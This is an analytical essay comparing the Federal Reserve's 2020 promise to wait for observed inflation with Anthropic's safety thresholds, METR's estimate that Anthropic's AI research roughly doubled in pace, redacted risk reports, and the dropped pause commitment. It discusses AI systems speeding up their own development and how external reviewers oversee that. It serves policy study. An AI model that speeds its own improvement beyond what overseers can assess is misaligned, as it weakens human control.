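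Whether a developer should act on doubt depends largely on what the action costs. To use invented figures, suppose an unguarded model past the threshold would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, an expected harm of $10 billion a year. If classifiers cost $300 million a year and would prevent all of that harm, they are worth having if the chance that the model is past the threshold exceeds 3%. If the only effective response is to withhold the model for a year, at a cost of $8 billion, the chance has to exceed 80%. With these figures, "cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for adding classifiers but not for withholding the model for a year.

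The real decisions follow this pattern. Anthropic found that the classifiers used only moderately more computing power and that it could run the whole ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost. The classifiers do sometimes block legitimate questions from biologists. All three companies accepted drawbacks like these while the evidence was unclear. None of these cases shows that a developer would act on the same evidence if the response were much more expensive. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in the same version of its policy that described the zone of ambiguity.

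If developers must act whenever they can't rule out crossing a threshold, they have a reason to improve their tests, because better tests are the only way to avoid unnecessary safeguards. If they had to act only when tests showed a crossing, a company with poor tests would never have to do anything. The objection that the first rule makes the threshold meaningless is therefore partly mistaken.

But acting on doubt makes the threshold less informative. Anthropic applied the same standard to Opus 4, which may well have been harmless, and to Mythos Preview, which probably was not. The policy required no extra step when the assessment changed from "cannot rule out" to "likely crossed". One of the main purposes of thresholds had been to persuade other companies and governments to act, but Anthropic found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for doing so.

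The rule also lets the developer judge whether its own case for safety is good enough. An outside reviewer could check that judgment. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request an external review of the company's Risk Reports, but it did not request one for the August report. A reviewer could have asked which of Anthropic's models would have crossed the novel-weapons threshold as it stood before May.

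## The Federal Reserve's wait for inflation, 2020 to 2022

In September 2020 the Federal Reserve promised to keep stimulating the economy until inflation had arrived. Before then, it had often raised interest rates because it forecast inflation, sometimes years before any appeared. The new policy was nearly the opposite of Anthropic's decision to add safeguards because it could not rule out a danger. Of the three central-bank cases, this one is the closest to scaling an AI model until a warning sign appears.

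### The promise

The Federal Reserve published a new policy framework on August 27, 2020. Under the previous one, adopted in 2012, it tried to limit "deviations" of employment from its maximum, the highest level consistent with stable inflation. The new framework mentioned only "shortfalls", meaning the Fed would no longer raise rates just because employment exceeded its estimated maximum, unless inflation or some other danger also appeared. The framework also introduced average inflation targeting. After a long period of inflation below 2%, the Fed would aim for inflation moderately above 2% for a while, so that the average was near 2%.

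Three weeks later the committee turned this into a conditional commitment, announcing that it expected to keep its interest rate between 0 and 0.25% until three conditions all held: employment had reached its maximum, inflation had reached 2%, and inflation was "on track to moderately exceed 2 percent for some time". Read literally, this allowed any level of inflation while employment was below its maximum, which nobody can measure. In December 2020 the committee added that it would keep buying at least $120 billion of bonds a month, which holds down longer-term interest rates, until it had made "substantial further progress" toward both goals.

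A clause let the committee adjust policy if risks emerged that threatened its goals. The Richmond Fed's 2021 note *What Does the FOMC's Shift in Fed Funds Rate Target Language Mean?* acknowledged that waiting for actual results carried some risk and cited this clause as reassurance, but the committee never used it. Robert Kaplan, president of the Dallas Fed, had voted against the September promise because he wanted to keep more flexibility.

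Investors seem to have understood the new approach even before the promise. In surveys reported by the Federal Reserve, the share of respondents who expected inflation to be above 2% at the first rate increase rose from 53% in July 2020 to 79% in September.

### Why waiting looked wise

The committee wanted to avoid repeating the rate rises that began in December 2015, which many of its members now considered a false alarm. *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s* (Eggertsson and Kohn, 2023) traces the framework to that experience. Officials had started raising rates when unemployment was 5%, just above the level they thought sustainable. Unemployment then fell to 3.7% without the inflation they expected.

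Research seemed to support waiting. By one widely cited estimate, a one-percentage-point fall in unemployment raises inflation by only 0.34 points. If so, letting unemployment fall a point too far would raise inflation from 2% to about 2.3%, while stopping its fall a point too early would keep more than 1.5 million people out of work. Officials also worried that inflation could be too low. If people come to expect 1% inflation instead of 2%, interest rates in normal times settle about a point lower, which leaves the central bank less room to cut them in a recession.

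This was a sensible reading of the previous decade, but a decade is a short sample. In *Did the Federal Reserve's 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?*, Romer and Romer (2024) found six sustained periods from 1967 to 2018 in which the Federal Reserve's staff forecast unemployment at least half a percentage point below the natural rate. Inflation rose in all four that began before 1990. The fifth, in the late 1990s, ended in the dot-com crash, and only the sixth, in 2017–2018, passed without trouble. The comparison is a little unfair to the framework's designers, because it relies on estimates of the natural rate made with hindsight for the years before 1989. Even so, the designers had drawn their lesson from the two most recent of the six cases.

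Romer and Romer also doubt that the false alarm did much harm. The Federal Reserve did not raise its rate above 1% until June 2017, and unemployment still later fell below 4%. If they are right, the committee gave up its safety margin to avoid a fairly minor mistake.

### What the committee knew, and when

In September 2020, officials did not expect inflation to reach 2% until 2024. Unless stated otherwise, the inflation figures below are twelve-month changes in the price index for personal consumption, the measure used for the 2% target.

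| Date | Inflation and jobs | What the committee did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Inflation had passed 2% in March | Called the rise largely transitory |
| June 2021 | Latest inflation figure 3.6% | Seven officials expected a rate rise in 2022 |
| September 2021 | Inflation 4.2%, unemployment 5.2% | Signalled that it might soon buy fewer bonds |
| November 2021 | Unemployment 4.8% | Began to reduce its bond purchases |
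| December 2021 | Consumer price index up more than 6%, unemployment 4.2% | Dropped "transitory" and sped up the end of purchases, but kept rates near zero |
| March 2022 | Unemployment 3.8% | Ended purchases and raised rates by a quarter point |
| June 2022 | Inflation at its peak of 6.8% | Raised rates by three quarters of a point |
| July 2023 | Inflation had fallen to about 3% | Raised rates to their peak of 5.25% to 5.5% |

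Evidence supported the belief that inflation was transitory. Prices were rising fastest for a few kinds of goods, such as cars, whose makers could not get enough computer chips. Waller (2022) reports in *Reflections on Monetary Policy in 2021* that the monthly increase in prices excluding food and energy slowed from 0.62% in April 2021 to 0.24% in September. Private forecasters expected much the same as the committee. Longer-term inflation expectations hardly moved, which was reassuring because in the 1970s people had lost confidence that inflation would stay low. But expectations may have been stable only because investors trusted the Federal Reserve to act, and that stability may have encouraged it to delay.

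Early jobs figures also misled the committee. Waller had wanted it to start reducing bond purchases in September 2021 if the July and August reports each showed 800,000 to a million new jobs. July's figure was over a million, but the first estimate for August was 235,000, when forecasters had expected 750,000, and September's was 194,000. Statisticians later raised both estimates. By May 2022, revisions had added nearly 1.5 million jobs to the growth reported since late summer, which showed that the labour market had grown quite steadily when it had seemed to stall.

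Waller believes that the committee would have raised rates sooner if it had known. This is plausible, though he was defending his own institution, and the falling unemployment rate was already a sign that the jobs reports understated job growth. The reduction in bond purchases that he wanted in September began in November, one meeting later. On that evidence, the bad data delayed the committee by about six weeks at this stage, and perhaps a little more afterwards.

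### Where the months went

Inflation passed the 2% target in March 2021, and the figure for that month was published at the end of April. If the warning sign is simply inflation above 2%, the detection lag was about one month. The committee first raised rates in mid-March 2022, ten and a half months after the figure was published. This delay between seeing a signal and taking the first step can be called the decision lag, and it is the first part of the response lag.

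In the first of the decision lag's two parts, which lasted about seven and a half months, until mid-December, the committee was waiting to find out whether the inflation would last. In a speech that autumn, *The economic outlook and a cautionary tale on "idiosyncratic" price changes*, Waller (2021) still described the next several months as critical for judging this. If the warning sign is defined as persistent inflation, the seven and a half months count as part of the detection lag, which then comes to almost nine months.

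The committee spent the other three months waiting after it had changed its mind. In December its members agreed that inflation had more than met their condition for raising rates, and most thought the economy could reach maximum employment fairly soon. Two days after the meeting, Waller called inflation "alarmingly high" in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2021). The committee kept rates near zero because employment had not yet met its condition. It had also decided to finish winding down its bond purchases and give investors plenty of notice before raising rates.

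The final part of the response lag, from the first rate rise until it affected prices, is much harder to date. Inflation peaked three months after the first rise, but falling energy prices explain much of the decline that followed. If higher rates take about a year to work, the whole response lag was nearly two years. By Waller's account it was shorter, because the Federal Reserve's announcements had already raised the interest rate on two-year government bonds from about 0.25% to 0.75% between September and December 2021. He equates this with two quarter-point rises. The effect was real but small compared with the later rises, which totaled more than five percentage points.

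The Taylor rule helps separate the committee's reasons for waiting. In September 2021 inflation was 4.2% and unemployment was 5.2%, compared with an estimated natural rate of 4%. That implies an output gap of minus 2.4% by the usual rule of thumb. The committee's own long-run projections implied an r* of 0.5%. The rule therefore gives an interest rate of 0.5 + 4.2 + 1.1 − 1.2, or 4.6%, when the actual rate was near zero. Official estimates of slack had made low rates look right under the same rule in the 1970s, but the 2021 estimates fell far short of justifying a rate near zero.

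If we instead assume, as the committee did, that inflation would return to 2%, the rule gives a rate of 1.3%. Most of the difference between the rule and the actual rate came from treating inflation as transitory. The promise to wait for maximum employment became more important in December, when the committee could no longer justify the difference by calling inflation transitory.

### How the framework delayed action

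Eggertsson and Kohn argue that the framework pushed policy toward higher inflation by design. They represent the old framework with a loss function, a formula that scores how far the economy ends up from the bank's goals:

L = (π − π*)² + λ(l − l*)²

Here π is inflation, π* is the target, l is employment, l* is its maximum, and λ is the weight the bank gives to employment. Under the 2020 framework, λ is large when employment is below its maximum and small or zero when employment is above it.

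This changes what a bank should aim for when it is uncertain. Suppose employment always ends up one percentage point above or below the level the bank aims for, with equal probability. If the bank gives shortfalls and overshoots equal weight, it aims for maximum employment. If it cares only about shortfalls, it can avoid them entirely by aiming one point higher. Aiming higher makes inflation somewhat higher on average, and the more uncertain the bank is, the further above the maximum it will want to aim. With the estimate of 0.34, the extra inflation looks tiny. But if inflation responds more strongly once workers become very scarce, as Eggertsson and Kohn think it does, the extra inflation could be large.

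They also think the committee misjudged how scarce workers were. In March 2021, unemployment was 6.1% and 76.9% of people aged 25 to 54 were in work, compared with 80.5% before the pandemic. Both figures suggested that plenty of workers were available. But there were already 0.88 job vacancies for each unemployed person, well above the average of 0.63 from 1993 to 2008. That ratio passed 1 in May 2021 and reached about 2 by March 2022, the highest since the Second World War. Many older workers had retired early, and spending had moved from services to goods, so the people looking for work often did not match the jobs on offer.

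Kaplan and his staff at the Dallas Fed published a warning based partly on this ratio in May 2021, ten months before the first rate rise. The warning sign was available, but the committee was watching other indicators. Eggertsson and Kohn suspect that the framework encouraged this, because a committee that mainly fears shortfalls will tend to trust figures that show one. They offer this as a possibility for further research, and it would be hard to prove.

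Romer and Romer agree that the framework slowed the committee down but disagree about which parts did so. They blame the committee's ambitious idea of maximum employment and its refusal to act on forecasts. In September 2021 officials typically expected unemployment to fall to 3.8% by the end of 2022. A rate rise at that meeting would have begun to affect the economy at about the time officials expected to reach their goal, yet they seem hardly to have discussed one. Romer and Romer think average inflation targeting made little difference, because inflation since August 2020 had already averaged 3.8% a year by May 2021. They also think the word "shortfalls" mattered little, because officials never thought employment was above its maximum.

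Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues (2025) estimate how the Federal Reserve set its interest rate before and after 2020, and reach a different conclusion. They find that it switched from reacting to current inflation to reacting to average inflation, which delays the response to a large surge in demand. The meeting records make Romer and Romer's account more convincing, because officials said repeatedly that they were waiting for the labour market. A central bank that waits for the labour market and then raises rates quickly could look statistically much like one that reacts to average inflation.

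### How much earlier action would have helped

The case against the framework is weaker if the inflation came mostly from events that interest rates could not have changed. Bernanke and Blanchard (2023), in *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, built a model to separate the causes. In the model, wages depend on expected inflation and on the ratio of job vacancies to unemployed people. Prices depend on wages, energy and food costs, and shortages, which they measured by how often Americans searched Google for the word "shortage". They estimated most of the model on pre-pandemic data, then calculated how much each factor added to inflation in each quarter from 2020 to early 2023.

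Shortages were the main cause of inflation in the second quarter of 2021, and energy prices explain much of its rise from late 2021 to mid-2022. According to the NBER's *Unpacking the Causes of Pandemic-Era Inflation in the US*, American crude oil rose from less than $70 a barrel in late summer 2021 to more than $100 for most of March to July 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The tight labour market added very little to inflation at first, and its contribution grew slowly. Bernanke and Blanchard later extended the analysis to other countries and found that tight labour markets "played almost no role in the inflation takeoff" there either, as reported in Axios' *Top economists give clues on what's next for global inflation* (2024).

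The model can be used to estimate roughly how much the delay added to inflation. In the model, a lasting rise of 0.59 in the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people adds about 0.7 points to inflation after six quarters. The ratio peaked about 0.7 above its level just before the pandemic. So even if earlier rate rises had prevented most of that increase, they would have lowered the mid-2022 peak in consumer price inflation by less than a point, from 8.9% to around 8%.

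That estimate probably understates what earlier action could have done. Shortages arise when strong demand meets limited supply, and low interest rates helped make demand strong. Bernanke and Blanchard themselves think that stimulus helped drive up energy and food prices early in the pandemic. They also modelled the labour market as affecting prices only through wages. Pierpaolo Benigno and Eggertsson allowed for a direct effect and found that a tight labour market made supply shocks more inflationary. If they are right, waiting did more damage than the estimate suggests, because the committee let the labour market tighten just as the supply shocks arrived.

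Eggertsson and Kohn claim only that an earlier start would have "shaved something off" inflation and allowed gentler rate rises, and they do not estimate how much. The timing supports their caution. Even if the committee had acted on the first reading above 2%, in spring 2021, most of the effect would have come in 2022. To prevent the inflation of 2021, it would have had to raise rates in 2020, when unemployment was very high and inflation was below target. A first rise in June or September 2021, six to nine months sooner than the actual one, is a more realistic alternative. It would probably have lowered the peak by between a few tenths of a point and two points, though the upper figure is little more than a guess.

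### What the overshoot cost

Inflation over the year to June was 4.0% in 2021, 6.8% in 2022 and 3.0% in 2023. Prices rose about 14% over the three years, compared with the 6% they would have risen at the Federal Reserve's 2% target. This left them almost 8% higher than if inflation had been on target, though a small part of the first year's rise was a rebound from the pandemic. Prices stayed higher because the Federal Reserve aims to bring inflation down to 2%, not to reverse past increases.

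Prices rose faster than wages. By the government's figures, average hourly pay bought 3.6% less in June 2022 than a year earlier. Bernanke and Blanchard found no sign that workers won extra raises to make up for unexpected inflation. This kept wages and prices from pushing each other up, but it also meant that workers bore much of the loss. Raising rates earlier could have prevented only part of that loss, because oil would still have been expensive.

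The late start also led to a more abrupt tightening. In March 2022 officials still expected rates of only about 2% to 3% over the next few years, as David Beckworth noted in a conversation published by the Mercatus Center. Sixteen months after the first rise, rates reached 5.25% to 5.5%. Bonds lose value when interest rates go up, and some American banks that held many of them got into serious trouble in 2023. Eggertsson and Kohn think the speed of the rises may have contributed to their trouble.

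Lowering inflation led to far fewer job losses than many economists had feared. Unemployment stayed between 3.4% and 3.6% from May 2022 to July 2023, while inflation fell by more than half. Employers mostly cut vacancies rather than workers. Shortages eased and energy prices fell. Because people still expected low inflation in the long run, earlier price rises did not keep causing new ones. An overshoot does much less harm when most of its causes go away by themselves, which a developer could not count on with a dangerous AI model.

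Jerome Powell, who was chair throughout, accepted that it had been a mistake to promise near-zero rates until both goals were met. In November 2022 he said of the promise, "I don't think I would do that again."

### The August 2025 framework review

The Federal Reserve adopted a revised framework on August 22, 2025. It dropped the plan to follow low inflation with moderately high inflation and returned to an ordinary 2% target. It also removed the word "shortfalls" and wording that treated near-zero interest rates as a defining problem for policy. When its inflation and employment goals conflict, the committee will again take a balanced approach, weighing how far the economy is from each.

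In the new text, the committee kept part of the lesson it had drawn from the false alarm. It still accepts that employment can sometimes exceed real-time estimates of its maximum without necessarily endangering price stability. In his speech announcing the changes, Powell added that acting in advance would probably be justified if a tight labour market or anything else threatened price stability. The committee can therefore act on a forecast again, but it does not have to act on low unemployment alone.

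The new framework adopted much of what Romer and Romer had recommended, including a return to "deviations" and acting on forecasts. They would have kept average inflation targeting for periods when rates are near zero, but the committee abandoned it. They had also advised using explicit promises about future rates sparingly. The September 2020 promise was a separate decision that went further than the old framework required, and the new framework does not forbid a future committee from making a similar one.

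## Anthropic's AI research threshold in 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a few lines of a revised prospectus for its sale of shares that it had met the capability threshold in its safety policy for AI systems that speed up AI research. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not claim that any existing model was past the threshold. Anthropic's policy lets the company act on a forecast, whereas the Federal Reserve promised in 2020 to wait for inflation it could observe.

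Faster research also affects every other threshold. Anthropic needed at least seven months to put its first strong biological safeguards in place. If AI progress doubles in speed, models would improve as much in seven months as they used to in fourteen.

### Two ways to reach the threshold

The threshold covers fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, where very fast research could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, which probably suits current models best and is easier to measure. Rapid progress in AI could also bring on the other dangers the policy covers very quickly.

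One way to reach the threshold is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for up to $5 billion a year would count.

The other way to meet the threshold is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. This requires that Anthropic observe, or expect, capabilities improving at double the baseline rate. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff, computing power or general productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

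To meet the policy's threshold, progress must be twice as fast as each of two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI made no significant contribution to its research. The other is the fastest rate it has observed without such a contribution, over at least three generations of models.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two normal years therefore bring 9 × 9, or 81-fold, growth, which a company moving at double the rate would achieve in one year. Eighteenfold growth in a year would be only about a third faster than the normal rate.

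### Why doubled productivity is not enough

Anthropic warns in the policy that doubling its researchers' productivity might not double the rate of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how large the difference could be.

Researchers mainly improve algorithms, which are only one of the two sources of growth in the policy's example. If computing power still grows threefold a year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold for total growth to reach 81-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that means three years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

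Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics for how inputs combine:

g = k × L^0.5 × E^0.5

Here g is the pace of algorithmic progress, L is the amount of research labour, E is the computing power available for experiments, and k is a constant. If E stays the same, tripling g takes nine times as much labour, and doubling L multiplies g by only about 1.4. In the policy's example, doubling L would raise the yearly growth from algorithms from threefold to 4.7-fold, and effective compute would grow about 14-fold in a year. Overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

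Cotra allows for algorithmic progress to speed up two to three times, which she calculates would take four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The result depends heavily on the exponents, which nobody has measured well. If labour's exponent were 0.7, tripling the pace would take less than five times the labour.

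Estimates of how much AI helps researchers vary too widely to settle the matter. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though it thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) used the same figure in several economic models and concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree. In a survey of AI users that METR (2026) published in May, the typical participant reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

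In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, estimating on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. That is close to Cotra's figure of ten, but people voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's earlier article *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold gain very unlikely if that meant everything employees did, including meetings and thinking, went four times as fast.

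### The February and August risk reports

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

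METR also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before it could fully automate it. This became the main issue within months. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February case relied heavily on evidence the public could not examine, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

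By August the answer was much less clear. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. An article carried by Webull reports that the company had also become less confident in this judgment because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more equivocal private version of the August report. Anthropic's central estimate of the overall acceleration was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was greater than two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures for one of Anthropic's leading indicators (measures that tend to change before finished models do). It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than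 the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any such estimate.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15, the date its report covered, was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned toward thinking that they had not.

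Other estimates rose during the autumn. Zvi Mowshowitz lists several in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), an article about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems. The estimate is at least 1.5 in Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model, and about 1.9 in November. The last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data, so an outsider who had only the public models would have underestimated the acceleration.

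### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main source for the November figure. METR worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

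The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR included unreleased models by dating each one to the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. METR then compared the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 with their growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 | Progress in one year, in months at the old pace |
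|---|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | 23 (18–34) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 | 13–35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) | about 24 (16–36) |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks. That assumption matters because the index has no natural unit. If the hardest tasks lie further apart in difficulty, recent models must have improved more to solve them. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to the uncertainty than the narrower interval.

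METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR based its overall judgment of about two partly on evidence it could not publish, and some members of its team did not agree with that judgment.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought other factors unrelated to AI had probably contributed in late 2025. By October 2026, it guessed, AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training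 on its own, though staff had seen early signs of such contributions.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for carrying out the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

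The explanation is reasonable, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help others speed up theirs. But outsiders then have to trust METR on the most important question, how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Anthropic had redacted nothing from METR's October review of a different part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. METR had better evidence when it looked more closely in November, but the public could see less of that evidence.

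There are also reasons for caution about METR's independence. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions, though it did criticise them.

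### How firm is the factor of two?

The comparison depends heavily on the baseline. Commenting on METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. The policy's baseline is the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has observed without much help from AI, but the earlier figure is a nineteen-month average, which can hide a faster stretch. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year for three model generations, the recent pace would be only 1.6 times the baseline. METR noted that a relatively slow period before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is.

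The baseline could also be too high, because AI was already giving researchers some help by 2025. Participants in METR's survey estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March of that year. If this help had raised Anthropic's rate of progress, a baseline that excluded it would be lower, and the acceleration would be greater.

The recent trend relies on few models. dprkay points out that two of the unreleased ones have the same dates as public models and guesses that they are versions of the same underlying systems. If so, they add little independent information. With so few models at the end of the series, one very strong model can look like a new trend. Estimates of the output gap have a similar end-of-sample problem. A one-time jump of 14 points on top of the normal 15 would also produce a 29-point gain in a year, but the next year's gain would be 15 again.

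Anthropic's Mythos models are the obvious candidate for such a jump. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump fairly well. A lasting change looked more plausible once METR added the newer internal models. dprkay combined the two explanations and found that the data fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, which would be an acceleration but less than a doubling.

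A different objection is that the change may have little to do with automated research. After METR published its assessment, nostalgebraist (2024) compared Anthropic's recent history with OpenAI's in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments that began in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then for anyone to credit them with the change. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models rose by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why this isn't the same effect of large-scale reasoning training, arriving later at Anthropic.

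This explanation has some support. The acceleration appears in Epoch AI's public index as well as AECI, and METR agrees that factors other than AI were probably important when the acceleration began. The 1.4 figure for all developers is also roughly what one might expect if OpenAI had made its gains earlier. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its four measures, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. An index made mostly of tasks that companies train for could rise faster than general ability.

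But nostalgebraist's argument is mainly about how the acceleration started, while METR's figure of 80% is about why it was continuing a year later. METR had evidence on this that nostalgebraist could not see. Both accounts could be right if reasoning training started the acceleration and AI assistance then kept it going. On a graph, a new training method might make the line steeper once, while AI that speeds up its own improvement should keep making it steeper. One year of data from a handful of models is too little to distinguish these patterns reliably.

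The result also depends on which baseline is used. METR's central figures are that progress is twice as fast as it used to be and that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. From these, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would now be without AI. This ratio is below two because other improvements would have raised Anthropic's pace to nearly 1.2 times its old level even without AI. Under a strict reading of the policy, the comparison with the old pace meets the requirement, but the comparison with the pace without AI does not.

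Cotra argued on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She compared the present pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and noted that the policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause. She had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version. Her reading of the attribution test is persuasive, since METR's estimate of 80% easily passes it. Her argument about the pace is weaker, because it relies on one of the two baselines and on an estimate that could easily be somewhat below two.

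The remaining condition is that the trend should lead to even greater acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Cotra expects better AI models to speed up research further and produce still better models. In her own model, however, new ideas get harder to find, so AI has to become steadily more helpful just to keep progress at its present speed. Whether the pace rises further depends on which effect is stronger, and the public evidence does not settle that.

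On the public evidence, it seems likely that Anthropic's progress has sped up substantially and that AI is a major reason. The chance that the observed acceleration had reached the threshold by early November is close to even.

### Three versions of the prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, is dated October 26. Zinner compared it with two later versions. In the first version, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred". In the November 2 version, it added that this had already happened and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

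In the third version, on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, relying on its forecasts and its overall pace. It added that it was still assessing the data and the implications. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. This does not contradict the filing, because the card assesses one model, while the filing concerns the company's rate of progress, including future progress.

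Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, so companies warn about many things that never happen. The prospectus's wording, "may imminently meet", is therefore fairly weak evidence by itself. The statement of November 10 is stronger evidence because it reports a decision the company had already made, and it gave potential shareholders another reason to worry just before the sale.

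Relying on a forecast makes sense for this threshold because a benchmark trend can show faster progress only after researchers have built the better models. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators". If Anthropic had waited until the index clearly showed a doubling, AI would already have been speeding up the next generation of models.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for future models but could not describe them. Earlier outside forecasts don't inspire much confidence either, because they were too low. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. These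 underestimates give some support for acting before the evidence is complete.

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, explains that experts disagree about automated research partly because they make different assumptions about how research works. New evidence may not settle the disagreement, because it may fit several of those assumptions. Extreme acceleration could therefore be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

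If Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, which METR considers plausible, the company took almost four months to recognise it. At the doubled pace in the policy's example, effective compute would have grown about fourfold in that time. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required it to test its models again after that much growth.

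## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, in the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could protect them. Anthropic had dropped the promise by November 2026, when it announced that it had met its AI research threshold. Under the new rules, meeting that threshold commits the company to pursue certain safety projects but does not require it to stop anything.

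Suppose tests in March had shown that a model was past a threshold, and the matching safeguards would not be ready until September. Under the original promise, Anthropic would have kept the model off the market for six months and trained nothing stronger in the meantime. Teams wanted to avoid such a delay, so they had a reason to finish the safeguards early. Anthropic calls this effect a "forcing function" and says it led the company to develop better classifiers for dangerous biology.

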